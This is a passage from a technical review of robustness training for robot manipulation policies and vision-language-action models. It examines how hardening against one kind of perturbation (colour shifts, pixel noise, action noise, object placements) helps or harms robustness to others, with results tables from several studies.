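| Long, ordinary training | 58.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long, random colours | 50.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

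The last column shows a diagnostic test in which Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the camera images while the policies were running, without further training. The ordinary policy almost always failed, while the one trained on random colours did about as well as before. LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart two objects of the same shape by colour, so a policy can ignore colour and still score well.

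The greyscale test alone can't prove that a policy ignores colour, because a policy might use colour when it is available but still work without it. To settle this, the researchers had a real robot arm pick a specified ball from a red one and a blue one of the same shape. They ran 80 attempts per condition on this task, and 40 on a simpler task with a single ball.

| SmolVLA success on a real arm | One ball, normal light | One ball, lamp attack | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, lamp attack |
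|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random colours | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In normal light, training on random colours lowered success on the two-ball task from 78.8% to 48.8%, a drop of about four standard errors, because the policy grasped the wrong ball more often. The ordinary policy failed 17 times and grasped the wrong ball in 2 of those attempts. The policy trained on random colours failed 41 times and grasped the wrong ball in 37 of them. Other failures fell from 15 to 4, so the training made the policy worse at choosing the ball but better at the rest of the task. In the 76 attempts where it either succeeded or grasped the wrong ball, it chose correctly 39 times, about what random choice would produce.

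The perturbation set was badly chosen for this task because a large hue shift can turn a red ball blue while the instruction still specifies "red". Some training images therefore contradicted their instructions. A policy could in principle infer the shift from the rest of the image, but learning to ignore colour is easier.

ChromaGuard, the researchers' remedy, leaves hue unchanged and varies the other four properties over the same ranges as before. The resulting policy never took the wrong ball in normal light, and did so only twice in 80 attempts under the lamp. The lamp's red, blue or green light changed the apparent hue of objects, which ChromaGuard's training had not done. Even so, on the one-ball task ChromaGuard did as well under the lamp as the policy trained on every hue.

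Watanabe and colleagues also tried variants of ChromaGuard on the two-ball task, with 40 attempts each. Success under the lamp fell to 60.0% when they stopped varying brightness, and to 45.0% when they varied brightness and saturation over narrower ranges. No variant took the wrong ball in normal light. Keeping hue fixed therefore seems to preserve the policy's use of colour, while varying brightness and saturation widely protects it against the lamp.

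Telling red from pink is harder for ChromaGuard because these colours differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which its training does vary. It still succeeded more often than ordinary training did, with 82.5% against 65.0% in normal light and 72.5% against 20.0% under the lamp. But in all 11 of its failures under the lamp, it grasped the wrong ball, which fits the idea that training had weakened the cues that separate red from pink.

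The evidence of harm comes mainly from one VLA. Watanabe and colleagues repeated the experiment with another, π₀.₅, which could hardly tell the balls apart even after ordinary training. It chose correctly in 38 of the 73 attempts where it either succeeded or took the wrong ball. Because π₀.₅ barely used colour to begin with, ChromaGuard could not weaken that ability much. ChromaGuard did not teach it to use colour either, and its success rate in normal light was 51.3%. The researchers suspect that the model's pretraining is the cause.

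### Why pixel noise and small shifts can conflict

In the two-ball task, only colour could identify the right ball. Perturbations can also conflict when two cues both indicate the right answer. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple image classifier.

In their model, each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong pixel follows a bell curve with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Each of d faint pixels follows a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

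If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. The sign of the strong pixel gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A single faint pixel is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign also gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

Two adversaries now attack the classifiers. The first adds noise, changing every pixel by up to 2η, or 0.04. The second shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction, which allows 7 × 7 = 49 positions for the strong pixel.

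| Accuracy in the example | No perturbation | Worst noise | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the strong pixel | 97.7% | 97.3% | Near 0% |
| Classifier that adds up the faint pixels | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Noise of 0.04 hardly affects the strong pixel, but it moves the mean of every faint pixel from 0.02 to −0.02 (for y = +1), so their sum usually gives the wrong label. A shift replaces the strong pixel with a faint one at the position the first classifier uses. With 48 shifts to choose from, the adversary can nearly always find one where this faint pixel has the wrong sign. The second classifier avoids this problem by leaving out the 49 positions where the strong pixel could land, which barely reduces its accuracy.

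A cleverer classifier might combine the two cues, but Tramèr and Boneh proved that this can't help much. For any classifier, the average of its error rate under the worst noise and its error rate under the worst shift is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where N is the number of positions the strong pixel can move to. Always answering +1 already achieves an average of 1/2. When N is large, a classifier with a 3% error rate under noise must therefore be wrong almost every time under shifts.

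The reason is easier to see in a related result, where the strong pixel is always +1 or −1 and the second adversary can change it by 2, enough to flip it. When the worst noise is added to images labelled +1, the strong pixel still points to +1 but the faint pixels point to −1. Flipping the strong pixel in images labelled −1 produces exactly the same mixture. No classifier can tell the two groups apart, so it must mislabel the same share of the second group as it labels correctly in the first. The average error is therefore at least one half. A shift can hide the strong pixel but not flip it, so in that case the two groups are only nearly identical and the bound is slightly weaker.

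Robot cameras are subject to both noise and small shifts, such as those from a loose mount. But Tramèr and Boneh point out that their model is much simpler than real data. A robot arm may also have a second camera and joint measurements, and the proof doesn't apply if either provides a cue that stays reliable under both perturbations.

### What training on several families costs

If two families of perturbation conflict, an obvious response is to train on both. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs. They attacked each training image with every type of perturbation, then trained either on all the results or only on the most harmful one. The combined models' error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of models trained on only one type. This increase is far smaller than the near-total conflict in the theoretical model would suggest.

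Tramèr and Boneh found that a digit classifier trained on three kinds of pixel noise seemed robust under gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. Training had made the gradients useless for finding perturbations that fooled the classifier, but those perturbations still existed. Tramèr and Boneh also found that noise combined with a small rotation could do more damage than either alone. Shi and colleagues found something similar with combined attacks on a walking robot.

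The harm also depends on the type of perturbation used in training. In the ImageNet experiments of Kang and colleagues, training against strong elastic deformation, which warps the image, improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced it under all four other types of attack. Compared with training that limits the change to each pixel separately (L∞), training that limits the total size of the pixel changes (L₂) gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks but higher accuracy under every other type. The training procedure was the same each time, so the differences came from the perturbations.

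### Game-playing policies that fail when the screen gets brighter

A classifier labels one image at a time, whereas a policy's mistakes change what it sees next. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies that play Atari games from the screen. Two adversarial training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, limit how much tiny pixel changes can alter a policy's estimates of how good each move is. Korkmaz compared them with ordinary training by measuring

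impact = (normal score − perturbed score) / (normal score − minimum score),

which is 0 if a perturbation does no harm and 1 if the policy collapses completely.

In one test, Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value to brighten the screen. The impact was close to 1 for the adversarially trained policy and negligible for the ordinary one. Adversarially trained policies were also more sensitive than ordinary ones to rotation, contrast changes and compression artefacts, over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

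Korkmaz explains this in terms of spatial frequency. Adversarial noise mostly adds fine detail to an image, while changes in brightness and contrast affect its broad patterns. Training against the noise could teach a policy to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so a brighter screen would hurt its performance more.

If adversarial training teaches a policy to ignore fine detail, blur should do it little harm, because blur removes fine detail. In the game BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on the adversarially trained SA-DDQN policy and 0.983 on the ordinary one, so training gave almost complete protection against a kind of change it had not used. The benefit was much smaller in Pong (0.805 against 1.0), and the RADIAL policy, also adversarially trained, had none in BankHeist (0.985). Rotation is also hard to explain this way, because Korkmaz classes it as a change in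 fine detail, yet adversarial training made policies more sensitive to it.

These results show that hardening a policy can make it more sensitive to other visual changes, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a robot. An Atari policy learns from one game whose brightness doesn't vary, so even ordinary training doesn't teach it to tolerate a brighter screen. VLAs start from models pretrained on varied images and may already tolerate changes in brightness before any hardening. Korkmaz's adversarial training also used tiny changes to individual pixels, whereas robot researchers often train against lamps, textures or patches.

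### Pixel noise and real robots

A policy can do worse under a new visual change because it has lost a cue, or because adversarial training has made it worse at the task in general. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) mostly shows a general decline in performance. Its experiments use a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads hand gestures that turn the following on and off, and another converts laser distance measurements into movement commands.

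The researchers trained three versions of the gesture network, against changes of 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels per pixel on a 256-level scale. People can't see even the largest of these changes. Across seven test scenarios, the versions misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively. The 18 errors were spread across all seven scenarios, including ones with a surgical mask, direct sunlight and artificial lighting. Accuracy on ordinary validation images also fell, from 98.4% to 92.8% and then 71.9%. Because the version trained against the largest changes was worse at reading gestures in general, its errors in unusual lighting don't show that it had lost a particular cue.

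The laser network's training guaranteed that it would never drive forward when a reading showed an obstacle within 20 cm, and the researchers tested three increasingly strict versions of this rule. The robot completed all seven scenarios with ordinary training, but only five, four and none as the rule became stricter. Under the first two versions, it failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those where the rule forbids doing so. However, a specially constructed laser scan could make the ordinarily trained network drive towards a large object 10 cm away.

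Lechner and colleagues call such failures conditional errors because they are concentrated in one region of inputs. The gesture errors were transient, meaning that a network fails on one input but handles very similar ones correctly. A third type, systematic errors, affects all inputs.

They also prove that this training tends to cause conditional errors. Training continues until the loss is at most δ everywhere in the protected region, and they assume that the average loss outside it is at least δ, so the expected loss inside is no higher than outside. But this compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't prove that the network does worse outside the region than an ordinary network would.

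Later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models to see whether larger networks and newer training methods would solve the problem. In one experiment, networks learned to steer a car from camera images recorded in summer and winter. Without adversarial training, most networks stayed on the road in all 200 simulated summer and winter runs. None could drive safely, even in these familiar seasons, after the strongest adversarial training. Adversarial training also caused more crashes for every type of network in the unfamiliar conditions of autumn and night, especially autumn. Larger networks coped better with adversarial training in the familiar seasons but were still unsafe in the new conditions.

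The gesture results were more encouraging. The researchers tested accuracy under attack with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and collected 459 new images to imitate real use:

| Gesture network | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 60.7% | 51.8% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary training | 0.8% | 94.1% |
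| Large vision transformer, ordinary training | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial training with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Weight perturbation adds harmful noise to the network's internal weights, as well as to the images, during training. This made the large transformer far more robust and left it about as accurate on new images as its ordinary version, but still five points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Lechner and colleagues conclude that, across their tasks, the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

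That conclusion seems too pessimistic for the large transformer, whose result suggests that adversarial training against pixel noise doesn't always reduce accuracy under new conditions. One possible reason is that a larger network can keep several cues and switch between them, as the policy with a changing w could in the bowl example. But the driving results show that size alone is not enough to prevent the loss of accuracy.

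### When visual training carries over to other visual changes

Visual training can also help with changes that it did not use. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, fine-tuned two VLAs, OpenVLA and π₀.₅, with reinforcement learning in simulation. They made two altered copies of each camera image:

- The first copy keeps the robot, the target object and its destination but replaces everything else with another background. The right action stays the same.
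- The second copy moves or turns the target object, so the right action may change.

The training loss is

L = L_PPO + αL_inv + βL_sens,

where L_PPO is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO. The term L_inv penalises the policy for acting differently on the first copy than on the original image. The term L_sens rewards it for acting differently on the second copy, up to a cap that stops this reward from dominating training.

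Average success under visual changes was 16.6 percentage points higher than with PPO alone for π₀.₅ and 9.1 points higher for OpenVLA. These averages include new distractor objects and textures, which resemble the changes used in training. But the policies also handled new lighting better, even though neither copy had altered the lighting. When Peng and colleagues used only the first copy, the policies still improved under new lighting and new object positions. Adding the second copy further improved robustness to changes that the policy should ignore.

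The researchers drew the altered images at random, so this was not adversarial training. The second copy could still help prevent cue suppression in adversarial training. In the two-ball task, for example, researchers could swap the balls' colours, keep the instruction the same, and reward the policy for changing its action. A policy that ignored colour would not earn that reward.

The effect of altered images also depends on which part of the system receives them during training. Reinforcement learning often trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates future reward and is needed only during training. In experiments with π₀.₅, *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) found that giving altered images to the actor made training collapse, and the policy never improved on its starting point. Giving them only to the critic improved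 success in unseen conditions without reducing it in familiar ones.

### Cameras as cues

Cue suppression could also affect how a robot uses its cameras. Many policies already depend heavily on one camera. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models and found that five were more sensitive to disturbances in the wrist camera than in the camera that views the whole scene. *MaskVLA* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT instead relied too much on its main camera after fine-tuning for a two-armed robot. MaskVLA hides the main view at random during training so that the policy learns to use the others.

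Training against patches in only one camera's view might unintentionally have a similar effect. The policy could learn to rely on the other camera and then fail when that one is dirty or blocked. A tester could check for this by removing each camera's view in turn before and after retraining, just as the greyscale test removes colour.

### Whether the search or the perturbation set causes the harm

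Most of this evidence suggests that the weakening comes from the choice of perturbation set. Watanabe and colleagues drew their colour changes at random, so an adversarial search can't have caused the loss of colour, and leaving out hue changes fixed it. Kang and colleagues' classifiers also transferred well or badly depending on the set.

This explanation fits the gesture network less well, because changes of two brightness levels leave a gesture clear to a person and so did not make the task impossible. The damage there seems to depend more on the network's size and the training method.

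None of these experiments separates the effect of searching for harmful perturbations from the effect of which perturbations are allowed. A direct test would train four versions of SmolVLA on the two-ball task, with and without hue changes, and with either random or searched perturbations. Comparing how often they choose the wrong ball would show whether searching makes cue suppression worse. It plausibly does when hue changes are allowed, because a search for harmful images would tend to find the shifts that make a red ball look blue. Without hue changes, searching might make the policy more robust to the lamp while preserving its use of colour.

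## Between images, actions, instructions and object placements

A robot arm can miss a bowl because its camera image was misleading or because its motors didn't do what the policy commanded. Both errors make the arm move wrongly, so a sensing error can sometimes be rewritten as an action error, much as the cart's extra load could be rewritten as a push. This doesn't work for moved objects.

### Rewriting a sensing error as an action error

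Let x be the correct observation and e an error in it. The policy's command is then

π(x + e) = π(x) + δ, with |δ| ≤ L|e|,

where δ is the resulting error in the command, and L is the most that the command can change per unit of change in the observation. The robot's next position depends on the command, whatever caused it. An attempt with sensing errors is therefore identical, step by step, to an attempt with correct sensing and action errors δ. If a policy has a robust value of 0.8 against all action errors up to size D, its success rate is also at least 80% under all sensing errors up to D/L.

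The set of action errors has to include errors that change at every step and depend on the situation, because δ does both. The policy must also act on its current observation alone, because if it has a memory, one false reading can affect many later commands.

L belongs to the policy, so retraining can change it. In an invented example, a gripper is x centimetres to one side of a bowl, and at each step it moves back by k times the distance it measures:

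x_next = x − k(x + e) + d.

Here e is the sensing error and d the action error, both in centimetres, and L = k. Suppose that the gripper starts on target and can still grasp the bowl from up to 2 cm away. The largest errors it can withstand at every step are:

| Correction strength k (invented) | Largest action error, D | Largest sensing error, D/k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 1.0 | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
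| 1.25 | 1.5 cm | 1.2 cm |

If retraining against action errors raises k from 0.5 to 1, the gripper withstands action errors twice as large, but sensing errors no larger than before. It corrects faster, but it also follows false readings faster. If retraining overshoots to k = 1.25, the gripper still handles action errors better than it did before retraining, but handles sensing errors worse. The D/L rule holds for each policy separately, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining will improve tolerance of both kinds of error.

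The rule is also less useful in the other direction. A policy that ignores its camera has L = 0, so no camera error can harm it, but it can't correct its course after a knock. Training only against sensing errors could push a policy towards ignoring its observations.

For camera images, the guarantee covers only small changes. If a bowl differs from the table in brightness by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, moving it from left to right changes no pixel by more than 0.5. If the correct command changes from −0.5 to 0.5, L must be at least 2. Robustness to action errors of up to 0.03 would then guarantee robustness to pixel changes of at most 0.015, or about four brightness levels out of 255. A rotated image or a dead pixel changes some pixels by far more than that.

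Reworded instructions have no natural distance between them, so L can't be calculated, but one can still measure how much a rewording changes the policy's command. Moving the bowl, unlike rewording an instruction, changes which command is correct. Training a policy to act the same way whatever it sees would therefore be harmful, because it would keep its old command after the bowl moved.

### Hardening a VLA against action noise or input changes

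Guo and colleagues trained versions of the VLA π₀ against action noise, input changes or both, so transfer can be compared in each direction. Before this training, small action errors were especially harmful. Noise of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, cut π₀'s success rate on LIBERO to 52.4%, and at 0.1 it failed completely. The researchers suggest that policies trained on fixed demonstrations get few examples of how to recover, so one error leads to unfamiliar situations and further errors.

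π₀ produces an action by starting from random numbers and moving them towards a suitable command. Its network predicts the direction v in which to move them, and training penalises the squared difference ‖v − u‖² from the correct direction u. For the worst-case action noise, the researchers change each number in a demonstrated action by up to 0.03, using three gradient steps to make this loss as large as possible. They then train on both the original and the changed action.

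This training uses only recorded demonstrations, so the policy is never trained on the consequences of a bad movement, which may be why the benefit is limited. The version trained only on action noise failed in more than half of attempts under a constant action error of 0.03, even though that error is within the training limits. Doubling the training limit to 0.06 hardly changed average success under action errors.

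For input changes, the policy has to produce the demonstrated action from an altered image or instruction. The researchers treat the choice of change as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. At training step n, they choose the type i with the highest

rᵢ + α√(ln n / nᵢ),

where rᵢ is how much that type has recently increased the training loss, nᵢ is how often they have used it, and α sets how strongly to favour rarely used types. Suppose that n = 100 and α = 1. If rotation has r = 0.5 after 60 uses, it scores about 0.78, while rewording with r = 0.3 after 10 uses scores about 0.98. The method picks rewording, although rotation currently looks more harmful. It also adds a small worst-case change to the pixels.

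| Success on LIBERO | Original π₀ | Trained on action noise | Trained on input changes | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Five action errors, average | 44.5% | 52.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Constant action error | 23.0% | 44.9% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Six image changes, average | 62.6% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 40.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
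| Image rotation | 73.3% | 64.1% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Image shift | 74.6% | 63.2% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Three instruction changes, average | 80.9% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 88.5% |

Training on action noise had almost no effect on image robustness on average, but the effect varied widely between perturbations. Success rose by 20 points under dead pixels and 4 under random pixel noise. It fell by 11 points under image shift, 9 under rotation and 8 under colour changes. Guo and colleagues cite the dead-pixel result as evidence that robustness to one kind of input or output can benefit others, but they don't discuss the declines.

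The sensing-to-action rule suggests why the results are so mixed. The action noise encourages the network to respond smoothly to changes in the action it is refining, but does not directly constrain how strongly the network responds to the camera image, so L for images could go up or down.

Transfer from input changes to action errors was more consistent. Success rose under all five action errors, by an average of 4 points, compared with 24 points for image changes. Most of the gain came from the constant error, under which success rose by 14 points, while the other four gains averaged 1.5 points. A constant error gradually moves the arm off its usual path, so the wrist camera views the scene from an unusual position. Training on shifted and rotated images may help the policy keep working there, but it would help less against a sudden jolt.

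The instruction results are harder to explain. Training on input changes, which included reworded instructions, lowered average success under instruction changes by 3 points, and training on action noise alone made little difference. Training on both raised average success by 8 points. The combination might work better than its parts, but separate training runs can also differ by chance, and the paper gives only one figure per version.

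The original π₀ was the publicly released version, while the researchers trained most of the retrained versions' vision-language part by adjusting only a small number of added weights. Some of the differences could come from this training method rather than from the perturbations. The paper also doesn't give the number of simulated attempts. With 2,000 attempts per condition, a common total for the four suites, the falls under shift and rotation would be far too large to be chance. With 500, they would still be about three standard errors or more.

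Domain randomization, which trained the policy on randomly chosen input changes, did not raise average success. The resulting policy averaged 61.8% over all 17 perturbations, slightly below the original's 62.6%, and its success with confusing instructions fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Removing only the bandit from the full method lowered the average from 76.6% to 69.3%, so the choice of perturbation type mattered. The researchers think random selection makes the policy overfit to a few easy types.

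On a real arm, they fine-tuned π₀ on only 25 demonstrations per task, then disturbed it with neon light, extra objects, miscalibrated motors, misheard speech and other perturbations. On one bowl task, ordinary π₀ succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed attempts and the hardened version in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65.0% and 95.0%, so additional ordinary demonstrations also made π₀ much more robust. The hardened policy had trained on the same broad families of disturbance, so this experiment tests transfer to real conditions more than transfer between families.

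### An unseen push

Guo and colleagues also say their method generalises to perturbations outside its training, such as external forces. In simulation, they pushed the robot along one axis with a force of 200 N for about five steps at a time, with 40 to 50 steps between pushes. The original π₀ succeeded in 37.1% of attempts and the fully hardened version in 40.8%.

This gain of 3.7 points is small compared with the average gain of 14.0 points over all 17 perturbations. Without the push, that average is 14.6, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.25. The gain would be about 2.4 standard errors with 2,000 attempts per version, but only 1.2 with 500. The method raised OpenVLA's success by a similar amount, from 15.0% to 18.2%, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

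A push is also partly familiar to a policy trained on action noise, since both move the arm away from where the policy directed it. The table's figures are consistent with this, as action noise alone raised success under pushes by 1.9 points and input changes alone raised it by 0.8. The push may have been too large for training with errors of 0.03 to prepare the policy for it. The researchers left external forces out of the real-robot experiments because such forces could have damaged the arm.

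### Cleaning the image without retraining

BYOVLA, which Asher Hancock and coauthors introduced in 2025, edits a policy's camera images without changing the policy itself. It looks for parts of the image that affect the policy's actions but don't matter for the task, then uses other AI models to paint over them. When Guo and colleagues applied it to π₀, average success under the six image changes rose by 4.0 points. Success rose by 22.3 points under dead pixels but fell under colour changes and image shift.

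BYOVLA's reported average gain across the other 11 perturbations is 0.0 points. Two of these, extra objects and lighting, are also visual, and BYOVLA gained slightly on both. Success fell by about 0.9 points on average under action errors and rose by about 0.9 under instruction changes, so small gains and losses cancel out in the overall average.

This is unsurprising, because cleaning an image can't fix a faulty motor. It is also weak evidence about whether retraining transfers, because BYOVLA doesn't retrain the policy, and a retrained policy might learn to move more carefully or recover from mistakes.

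The zero result also doesn't hold for every VLA. On OpenVLA, BYOVLA raised success from 59.1% to 69.5% with restructured sentences and from 49.3% to 62.6% with confusing instructions, but lowered it slightly when only individual words changed. Removing distracting objects might make a misunderstood instruction less harmful. But the OpenVLA results don't include a test without perturbation, so BYOVLA may have made the policy better at its tasks in general.

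### Which weaknesses occur together

If VLAs that cope well with one family of perturbations usually cope well with another, coping with both may depend on a shared ability. *LIBERO-Plus* allows this comparison across ten models. Success under lighting changes has a correlation of 0.83 with success under sensor noise and 0.86 with success under new backgrounds. Success under camera viewpoint changes also has a correlation of 0.83 with success under sensor noise.

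The pattern is different for the robot's starting position. Models' success rates with a changed starting position have a correlation of −0.05 with their success rates under changes in camera viewpoint, −0.22 with those under sensor noise and 0.07 with those under changes in object layout. For example, π₀ succeeds in 79.0% of tests with sensor noise but only 6.0% with a changed starting position, while UniVLA succeeds in 21.2% with sensor noise and 46.2% with a changed starting position. These correlations are rough because they come from only ten models, four of which are versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

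A shared cause can produce such correlations without any transfer between families. The wrist camera seems to be one such cause. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56.4% of tests with a moved main camera, 75.8% with sensor noise and 88.7% with changed lighting. A version without the wrist camera succeeds in 10.4%, 49.9% and 76.8%, but does slightly better from unusual starting positions (38.7% against 31.9%). Adding a wrist camera could therefore improve several kinds of visual robustness without improving the arm's ability to handle unusual starting positions.

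High robustness to rewording can also be misleading. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with an empty instruction as with the real one. When the researchers changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it usually went for the original object. It withstood rewording partly because it made little use of the instruction. This is another form of cue suppression, and a test that only rewords instructions can't detect it. The gains Guo and colleagues report on instructions would be more convincing with a test in which the new words require a different action.

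The researchers behind LIBERO-Plus also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per combination. Let s₀ be success without changes, s_A and s_B success with one change, and s_AB success with both. If each change reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, then

s_AB = s_A · s_B / s₀.

With rates of 95%, 60% and 75%, for example, the formula predicts 47%. Measured results for combinations were consistently worse than predicted. Good results on two families tested separately may therefore overstate how well a policy handles both together.

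### What broader fine-tuning data changed

The same researchers fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts under varied conditions. This is domain randomization, because they did not search for harmful conditions. The data covered camera viewpoints, lighting, backgrounds, sensor noise, reworded instructions and added objects, but no changes to the robot's starting position.

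| Success on *LIBERO-Plus* | Before | After | In the fine-tuning data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Added objects only |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Robot's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |

The starting-position result does test an unseen family of perturbations, and a gain of 8.6 points across 1,550 tasks is unlikely to be chance. But the policy still failed more than two thirds of the time, and ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, trained separately for each suite, already succeeded in 31.9% of these tests. The fine-tuning may therefore have recovered an ability that was weaker in the jointly trained version. There was also no control given the same amount of extra training on the old data.

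The training data probably limited transfer because the researchers made it by replaying the original movements in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that succeeded. It included familiar movements from many viewpoints and under many kinds of lighting, but no examples of how to reach the bowl from an unfamiliar position.

The layout test adds distracting objects, which the fine-tuning data included, and also moves the target, which the data left out because automatically generated demonstrations for such scenes were unreliable. The paper doesn't report the 8.9-point gain separately for each change. Before fine-tuning, several models could largely ignore distracting objects but did much worse when the target moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised its position.

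### Retraining on object placements

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) searched for harmful object placements, but in a two-dimensional cooking game instead of on a robot. One policy controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. Before the game starts, the attacker can make up to three changes, such as leaving a dish on an empty counter or putting onions in a pot. The task remains possible, but the policy may never have seen that arrangement.

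Wang and Liu find harmful arrangements by using gradients to estimate how much each change would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions, then combining the changes estimated to lower it most. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these arrangements can fail because a policy that never serves soup gets no reward to learn from. Their method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore first teaches the policy to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the normal kitchen, five arrangements from the attack and five random ones.

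| Average score over six kitchens | Normal | Random changes | Searched changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting arrangements | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

BAT greatly improved the policy's handling of object placements and also raised its score in the normal kitchen. The policy with varied starting arrangements used the same mixture of normal, searched and random kitchens but skipped the initial teaching stage. Its results show that much of the improvement came from practising in altered kitchens. No version was trained on random arrangements alone, so the table doesn't show how much the search contributed.

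Wang and Liu tested BAT only on placements, so their results don't show whether it also helps with false observations or faulty actions. RADIAL, one of the adversarial training methods that Korkmaz tested on Atari games, gives some evidence of transfer in the other direction, from observations to placements. Here it trained against tiny changes in the policy's observations. Under searched placements, it scored 26 points more than additional ordinary training, about 18% of BAT's gain, and it did better in five of the six kitchens. But this small gain came with a large loss in the normal kitchens, where its score was a third lower. The comparison measures transfer only approximately, because RADIAL trained its own policy from the start.

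### Retraining on object shapes

Goel and colleagues could have made a simple transfer test with two deformed USB plugs, which they printed for a real robot arm. They fine-tuned one policy on each deformed plug together with the normal plug, then ran 40 attempts per plug:

| Success on a real arm | Normal plug | Deformed plug 1 | Deformed plug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 90.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
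| Fine-tuned on plug 1 | 85.0% | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on plug 2 | 95.0% | Not reported | 82.5% |

The missing results would have shown whether each policy learned a general way to insert awkward plugs or only a way to insert the plug it trained on. In simulation, the researchers also trained one policy on five deformed plugs together. Its success on those five rose from 31.3% to 81.3%, but they report no results for deformed plugs it had not trained on. They also did not test the retrained policies under pushes, changed lighting or any other kind of perturbation.

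Grasping has similar weaknesses. *AdvGrasp* (2025) describes small changes to an object that largely preserve its shape but upset the balance of forces in a grasp. In a physical demonstration, a grasp on a 3D-printed object failed because it was unstable. Training on such objects might teach a robot to hold things more securely, which could also help when someone shifts the object's weight to one side or bumps the arm.

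An older experiment tested something close to the reverse of this, from disturbances to new objects. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, trained a two-armed robot to grasp while an adversary tried to dislodge the object, first by shaking the gripper and later by snatching with the other arm. They trained the grasping network to predict a value of 0 for a failed grasp and

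1 − α · p

for a successful one, where p is the adversary's highest estimated chance of breaking the grasp and α sets how much this matters. A grasp that just barely held the object therefore counted for less than a firm one.

The researchers then tested ten objects that the robot had never seen, with ten attempts each and no shaking or snatching. Success was 68% without adversarial training, 80% after the shaking stage and 82% after both. The difference between 68% and 82% is about 2.3 standard errors. The change varied by object, with success rising from 3 to 8 out of 10 on a water gun but falling from 10 to 6 on a hand tool.

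More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In a harder test with a weak grip, 16,000 extra ordinary grasps gave a success rate of 47%, while the first 6,000 grasps with an adversary gave 52%. But the test objects were ordinary new ones rather than shapes chosen to defeat the policy, and there was no comparison on familiar objects. The adversary may have made the robot better at grasping in general rather than specifically more robust to shape.

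### From moved objects to a missing camera

*Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did test another family of perturbations after training on placements. While one person demonstrated a task by controlling a robot, a second person moved the fruit or its container and changed the instruction partway through. The demonstrator had to adapt, so the recordings included corrections and second attempts. The researchers fine-tuned π₀ on 80 of these demonstrations and compared it with π₀ fine-tuned on 120 ordinary ones. The two sets contained a similar number of video frames.

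They then replaced the image from one camera at a time with a blank one, which neither set of demonstrations had included. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded in 55% of pick-and-place attempts on average, and the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in none. Attention maps suggest that the policy trained on disturbed demonstrations relied more on the remaining cameras. The researchers note that its demonstrations showed objects from more angles and more often partly hidden, which could have taught it to do so.

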